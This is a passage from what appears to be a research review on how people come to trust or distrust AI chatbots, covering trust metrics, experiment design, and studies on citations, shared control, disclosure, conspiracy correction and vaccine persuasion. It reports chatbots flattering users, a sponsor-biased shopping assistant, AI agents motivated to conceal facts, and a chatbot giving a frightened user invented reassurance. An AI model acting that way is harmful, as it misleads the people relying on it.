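Joint accuracy is the number of right answers she follows plus half the number of questions she works out herself. Before tuning, she follows 40 right answers and works out 55 questions, so her joint accuracy is 40 + 27.5 = 67.5. It rises to 70 + 12 = 82 with tuning A and to 70 + 6 = 76 with tuning B.

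B scores higher than A on how often she follows its answers, at 88% against 76%. But she follows B's wrong answers slightly more often than its right ones, at 90% against 87.5%. Of the answers she accepts from B, 79.5% are right, which is about what she would get by accepting answers at random. Tuning B has made her more willing to agree and left her unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

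Joint accuracy alone would not show this, because B still improves on the 67.5% she began with. The assistant is right more often than she is, so almost any increase in how often she follows it raises her accuracy. If she followed every answer, she would get 80%, which is better than B and only slightly worse than A.

The difference between how often a user follows the AI's right answers and how often she follows its wrong ones measures how well she discriminates between them. Studies should report it alongside her overall rate of following the AI. In a judge-advisor experiment, researchers can measure this more precisely by counting how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to good advice, and how often people whose first answer was right resist bad advice. If tuning the AI improves only the switching, it has made people more compliant, regardless of how much trust they report.

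These measures leave out the option of checking. Instead of accepting or rejecting the claim about her blood test, the woman can phone the hospital, which is sensible if the call is short and the possible saving is large. Chu and Huang (2026) scored such choices in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*. For each of 324 scenarios, they calculated the expected cost of every option, including paying for a check, and measured how much more a decision cost than the best option. They tested language models, not people, as the trusting party. Their results show why measuring whether trust responds to evidence is not enough. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choices when the evidence called for it in all 36 paired tests, but made the best choice in both halves of only 86% of the pairs. It was sometimes right to become more cautious after a partner's failure but bought far more protection than it needed. A user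 who permanently stops using an assistant after one trivial error makes a similar mistake.

### Common faults in experiments

Many studies have no control group, so they cannot show what caused a change in trust. Lit and colleagues gave every participant good advice from a chatbot first and bad advice last. Trust was much lower in the tasks with bad advice, and participants' comments suggest that the advice was largely responsible, but by then participants were also more tired and more familiar with the chatbot. A second group that received good advice throughout would have shown how much trust changed without the bad advice.

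Some comparisons confuse trust in AI in general with trust in one chatbot. Sun and Wang began with questions such as whether AI "has high precision" and ended by asking whether a particular chatbot was reliable. They properly used the opening answers to adjust for differences between people. Subtracting the first score from the second would not measure a gain in trust, because someone can distrust AI in general but trust a particular chatbot.

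Studies of sceptics are especially prone to regression to the mean. A low score on one occasion partly reflects a bad mood, a recent news story or a mistake on the form, and these effects usually fade by the next occasion. If the population averages *m* and scores on two occasions correlate at *r*, people who first score *x* will on average score *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*) the second time. With an average of 4, a correlation of 0.7 and a group chosen for scoring 2, the expected second score is 2.6. The group would appear to gain 0.6 points of trust even if nobody in it had used a chatbot. Random assignment solves the problem because sceptics in the control group drift upwards by the same amount.

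Participants may also guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who rates her trust before and after chatting with a friendly assistant can easily work out the purpose of the study. Lit and colleagues partly avoided this by pretending to test the chatbot's usefulness, but each task told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, which created a demand on their behaviour instead. Comparing groups that use different assistants but answer the same questions helps, because the questions then can't reveal which assistant the researchers prefer.

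Most experiments last only minutes, so they measure first impressions, which may not survive the first serious error. Sun and Wang's participants chatted for 5.8 minutes on average, about as long as a typical ChatGPT session but much shorter than most people's experience with a chatbot they use regularly. Long questionnaires used to make repeated measurement tedious, but Malle and Ullman have a ten-item version of theirs, and McGrath and colleagues cut the Trust in Automation scale to three items that predicted intentions much as the full scale did.

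### A design that could detect earned trust

In Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, researchers change a system's real quality and check whether trust changes. This suggests a better experiment, which would vary an assistant's manner and accuracy independently. Researchers would prepare two sets of answers, one 90% right and the other 60% right, and write each set in both a plain manner and the manner they want to test, creating four assistants. Since both manners use the same answers, a difference in trust between them could not come from one being accidentally more accurate.

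Some weeks beforehand, the researchers would measure people's trust in AI and sort them into low, middle and high groups. They would randomly assign people within each group to one of the four assistants. Participants would need some way to judge their assistant's accuracy, such as reasons they could check or the correct solution to every fifth question. Without that, even a sensible user would have no basis for trusting an accurate assistant more than an inaccurate one. Afterwards, participants would rate how much they trusted and distrusted their assistant, and the researchers would compare how often people followed its right and wrong answers.

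Two invented sets of results for the low-trust group, with trust on a scale from 1 to 7, show what to look for.

| Assistant | If the manner helps people judge quality | If the manner only pleases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 60% right | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Plain, 90% right | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| New manner, 60% right | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| New manner, 90% right | 4.6 | 4.5 |

Trust in the accurate assistants rises by almost the same amount in both columns, from 3.4 to 4.6 or 4.5, so a study that tested only those assistants would miss the difference that appears with the inaccurate ones. A manner that only pleases people raises trust by 1.1 points whether the assistant is accurate or not. A manner that helps people judge quality raises trust in the accurate assistant and slightly lowers it in the inaccurate one, so the gap between them grows from 0.6 points to 2.0. This wider gap would be evidence of earned trust,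 particularly if people also became better at following right answers and rejecting wrong ones, as they did with tuning A.

Real results would probably be less clear-cut. Trust in the accurate assistant might rise a lot while trust in the inaccurate one rose a little. The smaller rise would not necessarily be a fault, since strong sceptics may trust even a mediocre assistant less than it deserves. The record of which answers they followed would help to determine whether that was the case.

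The experiment would have to be large. With equal groups, the difference between two differences has twice the standard error of a simple comparison between the two manners, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. If the researchers were mainly interested in sceptics, they would need that many in the low-trust group alone.

A similar experiment could test whether trust responds to a conflict of interest. In one of McGrath and colleagues' stories, a shopping assistant puts phone plans from paying companies at the top of its list without telling the customer. Researchers could build two equally knowledgeable assistants, make one favour a sponsor, and disclose this to participants in an audit notice. Moral trust in the sponsored assistant should then fall. If the assistant's charm kept that trust high even after people had read the notice, the company would be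 avoiding a justified complaint.

A second session a week later could test whether sceptics keep checking the assistant's accuracy once they have come to trust it. The researchers would switch half of those who had used the accurate assistant to the inaccurate one without telling them, keep its manner the same, and record how soon people began to follow it less.

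## Which collaborative behaviours lower distrust?

An assistant behaves collaboratively when it works through a task with the user. Given the hospital bill, it might ask to see the woman's insurance policy before judging the emergency fee, show her the two lines it compared, and leave her to decide whether to phone the hospital. This could reassure someone who worries about errors or losing control. But most studies of such behaviour have recruited people who already use chatbots, so it is hard to know how well it works on sceptics.

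### Asking and adapting

An assistant can ask what a user wants and adjust its help when she seems stuck. A wary user might take this as a sign that the system is working on her problem rather than giving a stock answer.

*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) compared two versions of a small talking robot. Twenty-nine people each spent about half an hour playing a detective game with the robot. In the first puzzle, they had to identify the culprit among 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In the second, they searched technical logs that the robot could not access, so it could offer only general advice. One version answered questions and otherwise waited, occasionally saying "I'm ready for your next question." The other looked for signs of hesitation or frustration and offered hints and encouragement unprompted.

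People trusted the responsive robot much more. It averaged 67 out of 100 on a questionnaire about how the interaction felt, against 39 for the neutral robot, and 77 against 59 on another about how well the robot performed. But accuracy on the puzzles was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Those figures exclude five sessions in which the robot failed to understand most of what people said. For the remaining 24, the researchers estimated advantages of about 15 and 13 points on the two questionnaires, after adjusting for participants' attitudes to robots and fluency in English. Including the five sessions reduced both estimates to about 7 points, and the true advantage could plausibly have been zero. The lower figure may be the better guide for a designer, since people who use a talking robot at home will also have sessions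 that go wrong.

The responsive robot also differed from the neutral one in several ways. It gave encouragement in 36% of exchanges and expressed empathy in 13%, while the neutral robot did neither. It also gave helpful guidance more often, in 84% of exchanges against 68%. Better guidance is a good reason to trust a robot, but encouragement such as "You're asking great questions!" is not evidence of its competence. The experiment cannot show which of these people responded to.

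The evidence about systems that fail to ask is more direct. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) studied 31 people using Operator and Manus, two commercial AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks using a web browser and other software. Participants planned holidays, made slides or budgeted a $2,000 stipend while thinking aloud. The agent put one participant off by never asking whether she wanted one bed or two, or a room overlooking the pool. Others did not want to hand over their passwords, and some wished for a pause or stop button.

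But participants disagreed about how much they wanted to be involved. Some liked regular progress reports, while others found them overwhelming and wanted only the finished product. Shome and colleagues did not test a version of either agent that asked more questions, so they can report what annoyed people but not how much trust better questions would have earned. An agent that asks about every detail might annoy different people.

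### Sharing control

People may tolerate an imperfect system if they can correct it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. The researchers randomly assigned participants to edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. Participants said whether they trusted each plan and each result, and completed a trust questionnaire at the end.

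Sharing control had no significant effect on the questionnaire scores. On average, participants who could edit the agent's plans were no better at telling which plans to trust than those who could not. Three of the six tasks came with a flawed plan, and between 79% and 97% of the participants who could not edit trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and the group.

The flaws in the plans were easy to miss. One request called for two currency exchanges, but the plan put both into a single step, so the agent would make only one. Nobody who had to accept that plan got both exchanges done, and only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit it did. Editing also lowered the average quality of perfect plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

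Approving each action helped participants most when the task was a trip to Japan, because the agent often chose an itinerary that contradicted the request. Success rose from 6% or less to a little over 20%, so most participants still let the wrong itinerary through. Participants who shared control also found the work more demanding.

Control therefore lets people fix the faults they notice but does little to help them notice faults. Sceptics may be slightly better at spotting them. People with a stronger general tendency to trust automation reported much more trust in this agent (a correlation of 0.70) but were slightly worse at judging whether its results were right (−0.17). The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Current models would make fewer mistakes in such plans, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

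Users can also control a chatbot's manner. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people eight sliders for traits such as vibrancy, decency and subservience. Participants set the sliders before each conversation and could move one per turn during it. They talked to the chatbot about a stressful deadline, a bad dream and a difficult team at work.

Participants valued the control the sliders gave them and reported greater trust. But nobody used the same chatbot without sliders, so the study cannot show that the sliders caused this. All but one of the participants had used chatbots before, so the study offers little evidence about newcomers' trust.

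The sliders change how the chatbot sounds but not its knowledge. A user who dislikes gushing replies could make it more reserved, which might well make it easier to use. She could also make it flatter her, and trust it more because she chose the settings.

### Showing grounds

A system that cites its sources lets sceptical users check its claims themselves. In *SpheriCity*, Qayyum, Werner and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that answers questions about how cities manage materials and waste. It draws on 36 reports totalling about 2,800 pages and links its answers to specific pages. An expert who asks how coastal cities keep plastic out of the sea can open the cited page, check whether it supports the answer and judge how far a finding from one city applies to another.

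Six sustainability experts rated the chatbot's answers to 13 questions, and clear sourcing and explanations of context strongly shaped their trust. However, the researchers had prepared the answers in advance, so the experts did not use the chatbot themselves. The researchers compared three ways of finding relevant passages, which does not isolate the effect of the citations. Experts are also better able than most people to use citations because they know what the source should contain.

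Other users may never open a citation. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* starts from a theory in which trusting something means not feeling the need to monitor it. The theory predicts that citations raise trust and that people who trust an answer check its citations less. If that is right, citations could discourage the checking that makes them useful. Sceptics might be an exception, since they start with more reason to check.

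General warnings seem to do little to lower distrust. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy it seemed. This may be because such a disclaimer applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt. By contrast, when the assistant tells the woman that it cannot judge the emergency fee without her insurance policy, she knows which part of the answer is missing and how to supply it.

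### Withholding advice

A system that gives no advice cannot give bad advice or make a decision for the user. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes a chatbot called CASELy that was built on this principle. Students describe how they would handle a difficult situation at university, and the chatbot responds with Socratic dialogue, asking one open question at a time to help them think. It bases each question on what the student has written and refuses to recommend anything.

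The researchers tried CASELy on four students for about 15 minutes. The three who had the dialogue rated it 1.50 on average on a user-experience questionnaire that runs from −3 to 3. The fourth completed the other stages without the dialogue and rated it 0. A control group of one student is too small for a reliable comparison, and the questionnaire did not measure trust.

The interviews are ambiguous too. One student said that CASELy tells you you are thinking correctly whether you are or not. Hassan and colleagues cite this comment as evidence that CASELy avoids flattery, but taken literally it sounds like a description of sycophancy. CASELy is also less reticent than the principle suggests, because it scores students' answers, lists areas for improvement and suggests exercises before the dialogue begins.

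Asking questions without giving advice makes most sense when users know the subject best, as they do with their own feelings. If the woman asked whether the hospital had charged her twice and the assistant replied "What makes you suspect that?", the decision would still be hers, but she would lack the facts to make it. She would also learn nothing about the assistant's accuracy, because it would have made no claim she could check. The assistant would serve her better by giving her the facts and leaving the decision to her.

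### Disclosing motives

Some sceptics suspect that an assistant serves someone else's interests. If they are right, an honest assistant would tell them so, but they may not like it any more for admitting it.

In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 290 Americans talk with an AI whose goals partly conflicted with theirs. Some negotiated a salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. Others talked with an AI that had a reason to hide something, such as a sales agent that could sell more by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable, or a health official that might prevent panic by playing down travel restrictions. Most participants occasionally saw the AI's internal reasoning, the text it produces while working out a reply. The rest saw only the replies.

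In at least four of the five scenarios, people who saw the AI's reasoning rated the AI as less truthful. In the sales and health scenarios, however, a language model that judged the conversations rated the AI as more truthful when its reasoning was visible.

If the model judged correctly, users trusted the AI less when it was more honest. But a participant who can see that a sales agent has a reason to mislead her is right to be on guard, even if it has told her the truth so far. On that reading, disclosure worked as it should, because it gave people grounds for distrust that the other participants lacked. A company that judged its assistant only by trust scores would conclude that it should hide the assistant's reasoning.

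These results are tentative. The researchers estimated the relative strength of many effects without testing whether each was statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, only about a dozen people in each scenario talked to the version that hid its reasoning. Excerpts from a model's reasoning also differ from a plain statement such as "this lender pays us for referrals". They may seem odd to people, and they can make the system seem open while leaving out the motive that matters.

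The researchers also ran 2,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both the AI and the human. In the simulated hiring negotiations, the personality assigned to the human mattered most. With real people, the AI's characteristics mattered more, particularly whether it showed its reasoning. In the sales scenario, visible reasoning lowered the model judge's truthfulness ratings with simulated customers and raised them with real ones. A developer who tested visible reasoning only on simulated users could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

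### Inviting inspection

A company could also invite sceptics to look for faults themselves. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants could talk to it about anything and flag whatever they objected to. They held 551 conversations, mostly on topics related to their everyday use of chatbots.

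People looking for problems in a chatbot often failed to find the ones they expected. Afterwards, they considered the chatbot more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found faults. Trust could rise quickly even among people who started out sceptical. Those who began with a better opinion of the chatbot were less likely to flag any problems.

This is a warning to designers rather than a recipe for winning over sceptics, because participants averaged only about two conversations each, and two conversations without a fault are weak evidence. Suppose a biased chatbot shows its bias in 5% of conversations. The chance that the bias appears in neither of two conversations is 0.95², or about 90%. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the chatbot was biased should still put it at about 47% after seeing no bias in two conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing the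 bias at least once, they would need 59 conversations, and they would have to recognise it when it appeared.

A sceptical user would miss some biases however carefully she read. If a chatbot tends to recommend lower salary demands to women than to men, each answer may look sensible on its own. To find the bias, she would have to ask the same question many times, changing only the stated sex of the person asking, and compare the averages.

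Participants were less systematic. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the research from one of the universities involved, many treated the session as a personal audit and assumed that a chatbot was reliable if it made no mistakes. They tended to look for glaring problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes. A professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations also made the chatbot seem reliable. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that users tend to see its replies as deliberate and reasoned, although a model produces them by probability.

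The rise in trust among people who did find faults is more worrying. Finding faults should usually lower trust if finding none is a reason to raise it. The rise is reasonable in some cases, because a sceptic who expected constant errors and found only one has learned that the chatbot is better than she feared. But when trust rises whatever people find, much of the increase probably comes from spending time with a fluent and helpful chatbot. The study cannot separate this effect from the effect of probing, because nobody used the chatbot without probing it. Some of the rise among sceptics could also be regression to the mean, although that would not explain a rise in the whole group's average.

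An open invitation to "try to break it" would therefore be an easy way for a company to gain trust without revealing much. The invitation would be more useful if it included tests that experts had designed to expose known weaknesses, such as pairs of questions that differ only in the sex of the person asking. Users would then have some chance of finding faults.

According to the University of Maryland account, future systems might also deliberately break their charismatic tone or manipulate their outputs so that users have to verify information. Unless the company told people about it, a doctored answer would be much like the staged arithmetic slip on the hospital bill, even though the answer was meant to make people more careful.

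### How sceptics become regular users

These experiments were too short to show how a sceptic comes to consult a chatbot every day. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) recruited 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept a diary of these conversations for two weeks and then gave interviews, and 22 also shared transcripts.

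Half of them described how they had felt about chatbots before using them much, and some had been sceptical. One woman, whom the researchers call Astrid, had seen "no point in sharing the emotional feelings with the robot". When the study took place, she wrote that the chatbot was "much more positive than anyone else in my life".

Part of the change came from checking the chatbot's answers. Eleven participants said they trusted it more after confirming that what it told them was credible. One noticed that its advice resembled her doctor's, and another liked being able to ask for references. Trust based on checking is somewhat connected to the quality of the answers, but references are little evidence of quality until someone reads them.

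Seventeen participants also described learning to shape the chatbot's replies through instructions, feedback or better prompts. One liked the chatbot because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond", and another trusted it a bit more after giving it specific instructions. Shaping replies this way could make the chatbot more useful, for example if a user told it to challenge her, but it could equally make the chatbot more agreeable. About half of the participants already worried that chatbots tell people what they want to hear.

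In the transcripts, the chatbots sometimes spoke to participants in a familiar way. With ten participants, the chatbot adopted words, names or a style that they liked, calling one "mate" and another "brother" and answering a third's "lol" with "LOL". It complimented or encouraged 16 participants. In 42 of the 75 conversations, it asked a personal question within its first three messages. The answers can include facts that the advice depends on, but such questions can also make a conversation feel intimate before the chatbot has said anything useful.

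One participant feared that an abusive relative would track them down. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in the same situation and that none of their abusers had found or harassed them. It had no way of knowing that. The reply might comfort a frightened person and lead them to trust the chatbot more, which could be dangerous.

Volpato and colleagues warn that familiarity can feel like trust even when a person has never weighed the benefits of relying on something against the risks. If a less accurate model replaced the current one but used the same pet names, a user who compared its advice with her doctor's might notice the change, but one who just felt at home with it probably would not.

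The study cannot show how often sceptics come to trust chatbots. It recruited only frequent users, so it missed anyone who had tried a chatbot, disliked it and given up. Participants also recalled their early doubts only after chatbots had become part of their lives. Most said they judged the chatbot's replies for themselves, but the researchers did not test how well they did so.

### Ranking the behaviours

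The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest, giving most weight to random assignment and then to the number of people.

| Behaviour | Main evidence | Effect on trust | Does it help users judge the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing control of a task | 248 people, randomly assigned | No significant change | A little, but most people missed the faults |
| Disclosing motives | 290 people, randomly assigned, no significance tests | The AI seemed less truthful in most scenarios | Yes, if the disclosure is accurate |
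| Inviting inspection | 254 people, no comparison group | Rose whether or not people found faults | Only if they know what to test |
| Asking and adapting | 29 people, partly random assignment | Rose, but uncertain once failed sessions are included | A little, if the questions show what the answer depends on |
| Adjusting personality | 60 people, no comparison group | Unclear | No |
| Showing grounds | Six experts rating prepared answers | Sourcing shaped experts' trust | Yes, if they open the sources |
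| Withholding advice | Four students, one of them the control | Not measured | No, because there is no advice to check |

If the behaviours were ranked by how much they help users judge the system, showing grounds would move from near the bottom to the top, followed by disclosing motives. Inviting inspection could rank alongside them if users received good tests, but would rank well below them if it were only an open invitation to chat. Adjusting the personality would come last or close to it.

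The case for showing grounds therefore rests mostly on reasoning, and this behaviour most needs an experiment. Researchers could vary accuracy and source links independently, and record who opens the links. The links should lower trust in the inaccurate assistant among people who open them. If they raise trust even in this group, they are making the assistant seem reliable without helping people notice its errors.

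## Do facts, balance or warmth win over people who doubt?

Someone can trust a chatbot and still reject what it tells her about the moon landing, because she doubts the landing itself or the governments, scientists and newspapers behind the usual account. The chatbot could try to win her over by giving evidence, by presenting several viewpoints and letting her choose, or by being kind. Researchers have tried these approaches on conspiracy believers and hesitant parents, but most measured either trust in the chatbot or changes of mind, not both.

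### Facts

In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand investigated why chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories. In two experiments they published in 2024, people talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief in it fell by about 20% on average (Axios, *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories*, 2024). This needed explaining because corrections usually do little to change committed believers' minds. People might have deferred to a machine they considered neutral, enjoyed having a patient listener, given in to the amount of text or found the evidence convincing.

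The new experiments used much the same procedure. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. A language model condensed their answer into one statement, which participants rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). An AI then argued against the theory, and they rated the statement again. In one experiment, 1,290 American adults, whose first ratings averaged 81.8, talked to GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned them to the original dialogue or to a version with one change.

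| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Informing | Told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Brief | Told the AI to keep its replies short, which halved their length | 13.8 |
| Debate | Presented the exchange to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Open aim | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
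| No facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the original. In that version, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked them to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Specific factual claims, such as that a rod along the top edge of the Apollo flag held it out, averaged fewer than one per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

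"Facts" here includes reasoning and sources, because the instruction removed those too. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, which is over half the size of the original effect. Apparent neutrality or a friendly format may therefore contribute something, but the effect doesn't seem to depend on either.

The informing version is also a good test of warmth, because the AI made much less effort to build rapport when told to inform rather than persuade. Belief still fell just as far. Costello and colleagues also had a language model rate the AI's opening messages for different strategies. Messages that scored one standard deviation higher on factual rebuttal were associated with a further fall in belief of about 4.9 points, while rapport made almost no difference.

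For a designer who wants to avoid manipulation, the most useful result may be that telling people the AI would try to change their minds reduced the average fall only from 10.9 to 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The true reduction could still be as large as six points, but the best estimate is about two.

The other experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation itself mattered. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue and by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons. It fell by only 1.4 among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated, so regression to the mean explains very little of the effect. Of those who began above the midpoint and had the full dialogue, 23% ended below it. But the average rating afterwards was still 65.9, so most people became less sure of their theory but were still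 inclined to believe it.

None of this shows that people can tell good evidence from bad. An AI that argued for a conspiracy theory with invented figures might also win people over, as some of the misleading explanations in Fan and colleagues' experiment did.

### What if the doubter also distrusts AI?

In both new experiments, people who named a conspiracy theory they believed trusted AI about as much as people who named none. But some people doubt both the official account and AI, and they are the hardest for a chatbot to win over.

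To see how such people respond, Costello and colleagues pooled their GPT-5.2 experiment with the two from 2024, which gave them 2,594 people. Before the conversation, all of them had rated the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. At average trust, the dialogue lowered belief by 14.1 points more than an unrelated chat did. Each extra point of trust added 2.13 points to this effect:

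**expected effect = 14.1 + 2.13 × (person's trust − average trust)**

A sceptic whose trust is two points below the average would move about 9.8 points (14.1 − 4.26), about 70% as far as a person with average trust. Allowing for the uncertainty in the slope alone, her shift could be anywhere from 7.8 to 11.9 points.

The three experiments separately give similar answers, although their slopes differ.

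| Experiment | Effect at average trust | Extra effect per point of trust | Expected effect two points below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | 17.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| 2024, second | 12.8 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| 2026, with GPT-5.2 | 13.2 | 1.2 | 10.9 |

In the GPT-5.2 experiment alone, the link between trust and the size of the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance. The link is clear in the pooled data, but if it is roughly a straight line, the expected effect would reach zero only at a trust score 6.6 points below the average. The whole scale spans six points, so even people with the lowest possible trust should be persuaded somewhat.

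A designer cannot infer from the slope what would happen if she made users trust AI more, because nobody randomly assigned people to trust or distrust it. People who distrust AI may also distrust the experts whose findings it cites, and raising their opinion of AI would not remove that doubt.

Deference to machines doesn't seem to be the main reason that talking to an AI can weaken belief in conspiracies. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reported on a study in which belief fell whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a person.

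Other kinds of resistance mattered less than one might expect. Even among people whose friends and family mostly believed the theory, the full dialogue lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did. People who had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as everyone else, but those who remembered the arguments as weak changed theirs somewhat less. They may have heard bad arguments, or they may find any opposing argument weak.

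### Balance

A chatbot can also avoid taking sides. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, built a chatbot called Infobot that offered eight news headlines about climate change. Four presented the mainstream view, two alleged a secret agenda or plot, and two opposed what the researchers call climate change alarmism. Users had to click on at least four headlines and read the summaries.

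Conspiracy believers trusted a chatbot called Infobot more than other participants did, although the researchers had expected them to distrust it because it showed them so much they disagreed with. In a study of 177 Americans, people who believed in many conspiracy theories gave it an average of 5.48 out of 7 for trust, and people who believed in few gave it 4.39. In a smaller study, the averages were 5.54 among 23 people who believed in climate conspiracies and 4.54 among 35 who did not.

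Neither study had a comparison chatbot that presented only one side, so it is unclear whether balance won the believers over. Believers might have trusted any news chatbot more than other people did. The researchers had also told all participants beforehand that such chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items", so people may partly have rated that description rather than the chatbot.

Age is another possible explanation for the result in the larger study. About half of the believers were between 26 and 40, compared with about one in six of the others, and younger people may simply like chatbots more. Believers in that study were also no less likely than the others to accept that humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged them. The smaller study is more convincing on both points, because it selected people for their views on climate and its two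 groups were closer in age, but it included only 23 believers.

It is also unclear whether balance made anyone consider the other side. In the larger study, mainstream articles made up 55% of believers' choices and 57% of non-believers'. But believers spent much less time than non-believers on three of the four mainstream articles, including one where they averaged 13 seconds against non-believers' 30. They also spent less time on one of the alternative articles, so part of the difference may be that they read faster in general. Dubey and colleagues did not test whether anyone's beliefs about the climate changed.

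The researchers suggest that believers liked Infobot because they feel mainstream media leave out views like theirs. If so, they liked it partly because it included their own opinions, which is similar to why people like a chatbot that agrees with them.

Showing multiple viewpoints risks false balance, which means giving two positions equal space when the evidence for them is far from equal. In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, Dubey said that scientists do not genuinely dispute climate change, yet Infobot had shown mainstream and alternative views side by side. She worried that the feature that made it appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation". A reader new to the subject who saw four headlines on each side could reasonably infer that experts were evenly split.

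This kind of trust also fails the test for earned trust. If someone replaced the four alternative articles with worse ones full of invented figures, Infobot would still offer four of each, and a user who trusted it for being even-handed would have no reason to trust it less.

Giving each side equal space is easier to defend when people disagree about values than about facts. How much today's taxpayers should spend to protect people in 2100 is partly a moral question, and a chatbot can present several answers without misleading anyone. On a factual question, such as whether burning coal warms the planet, a chatbot could answer a doubter fairly by stating her objection accurately, giving the best reply to it and saying how much evidence supports each side. This approach might well earn less trust than Infobot did. An experiment could compare it with an equal-space version and measure both trust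 and what people believe afterwards.

### Warmth

Vaccination is a good test of a sympathetic manner, because hesitant parents are worried about their children and may resent a lecture. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada for *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025). Each had a child old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. The children were unvaccinated, or their parents were unsure whether they were. On average, parents put the likelihood of vaccinating within a year at 27 out of 100.

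The researchers randomly assigned parents to one of four groups. One group read official health material from their own country for at least three minutes. Two others talked to a GPT-4o chatbot for at least as long, with one chatbot using its default style and the other a conversational style limited to three sentences per message. The fourth group received nothing. The researchers gave both chatbots each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and instructed them to acknowledge concerns, correct errors and persuade.

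The table gives the increase in parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating, compared with the group that received nothing. An asterisk marks increases that could be due to chance.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Default chatbot | 12.1 | 3.3* | 3.7* |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0* |

Parents rated the default chatbot as more empathetic than the official material, by a third of a point on a five-point scale, but it persuaded them no better. The conversational chatbot didn't seem more empathetic, although informal messages are supposed to feel more like talking to a person. The default chatbot wrote about 820 words per conversation, more than twice as many as the conversational one, and parents may have found the longer replies more attentive.

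By day 45, neither chatbot's effect was distinguishable from zero, while the official leaflet still had a modest effect. The leaflet's lead over the default chatbot that day was 2.2 points, but the difference could plausibly have been anything from 6.1 points in the leaflet's favour to 1.8 in the chatbot's, so the leaflet's effect may not have lasted longer. The safer conclusion is that chatbots showed no advantage over a well-written leaflet when people spent three minutes with either.

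Sehgal and colleagues also found no increase in the number of parents who said they had vaccinated their child. The trial was too small to rule one out, since the odds of vaccination after the default chatbot could have been anywhere from slightly lower than with no message to more than three times as high. Forty-five days is also a short time to arrange an appointment, and a conversation doesn't change the cost of vaccination or access to it.

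The trial may make the chatbots look slightly better than they were, because 39 and 33 parents in the two chatbot groups opened the survey but left before answering the main question, compared with 9 in the leaflet group. The researchers filled in the missing answers statistically, which works only if the parents who left resembled those who stayed. Those who left were slightly more hesitant about vaccines, and they may include parents who could not bear to discuss their child with a chatbot.

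Parents who trusted AI a great deal did not respond significantly differently from other parents. This doesn't necessarily contradict the conspiracy experiments, because comparing two broad groups in a trial this size could easily miss a link as modest as the one they found.

As in the conspiracy transcripts, evidence and references to trusted experts were associated with higher intentions to vaccinate, and personal empathy with lower ones. Empathy may not have lowered parents' intentions, though, because worried parents draw more sympathy from the chatbot and are also less likely to vaccinate.

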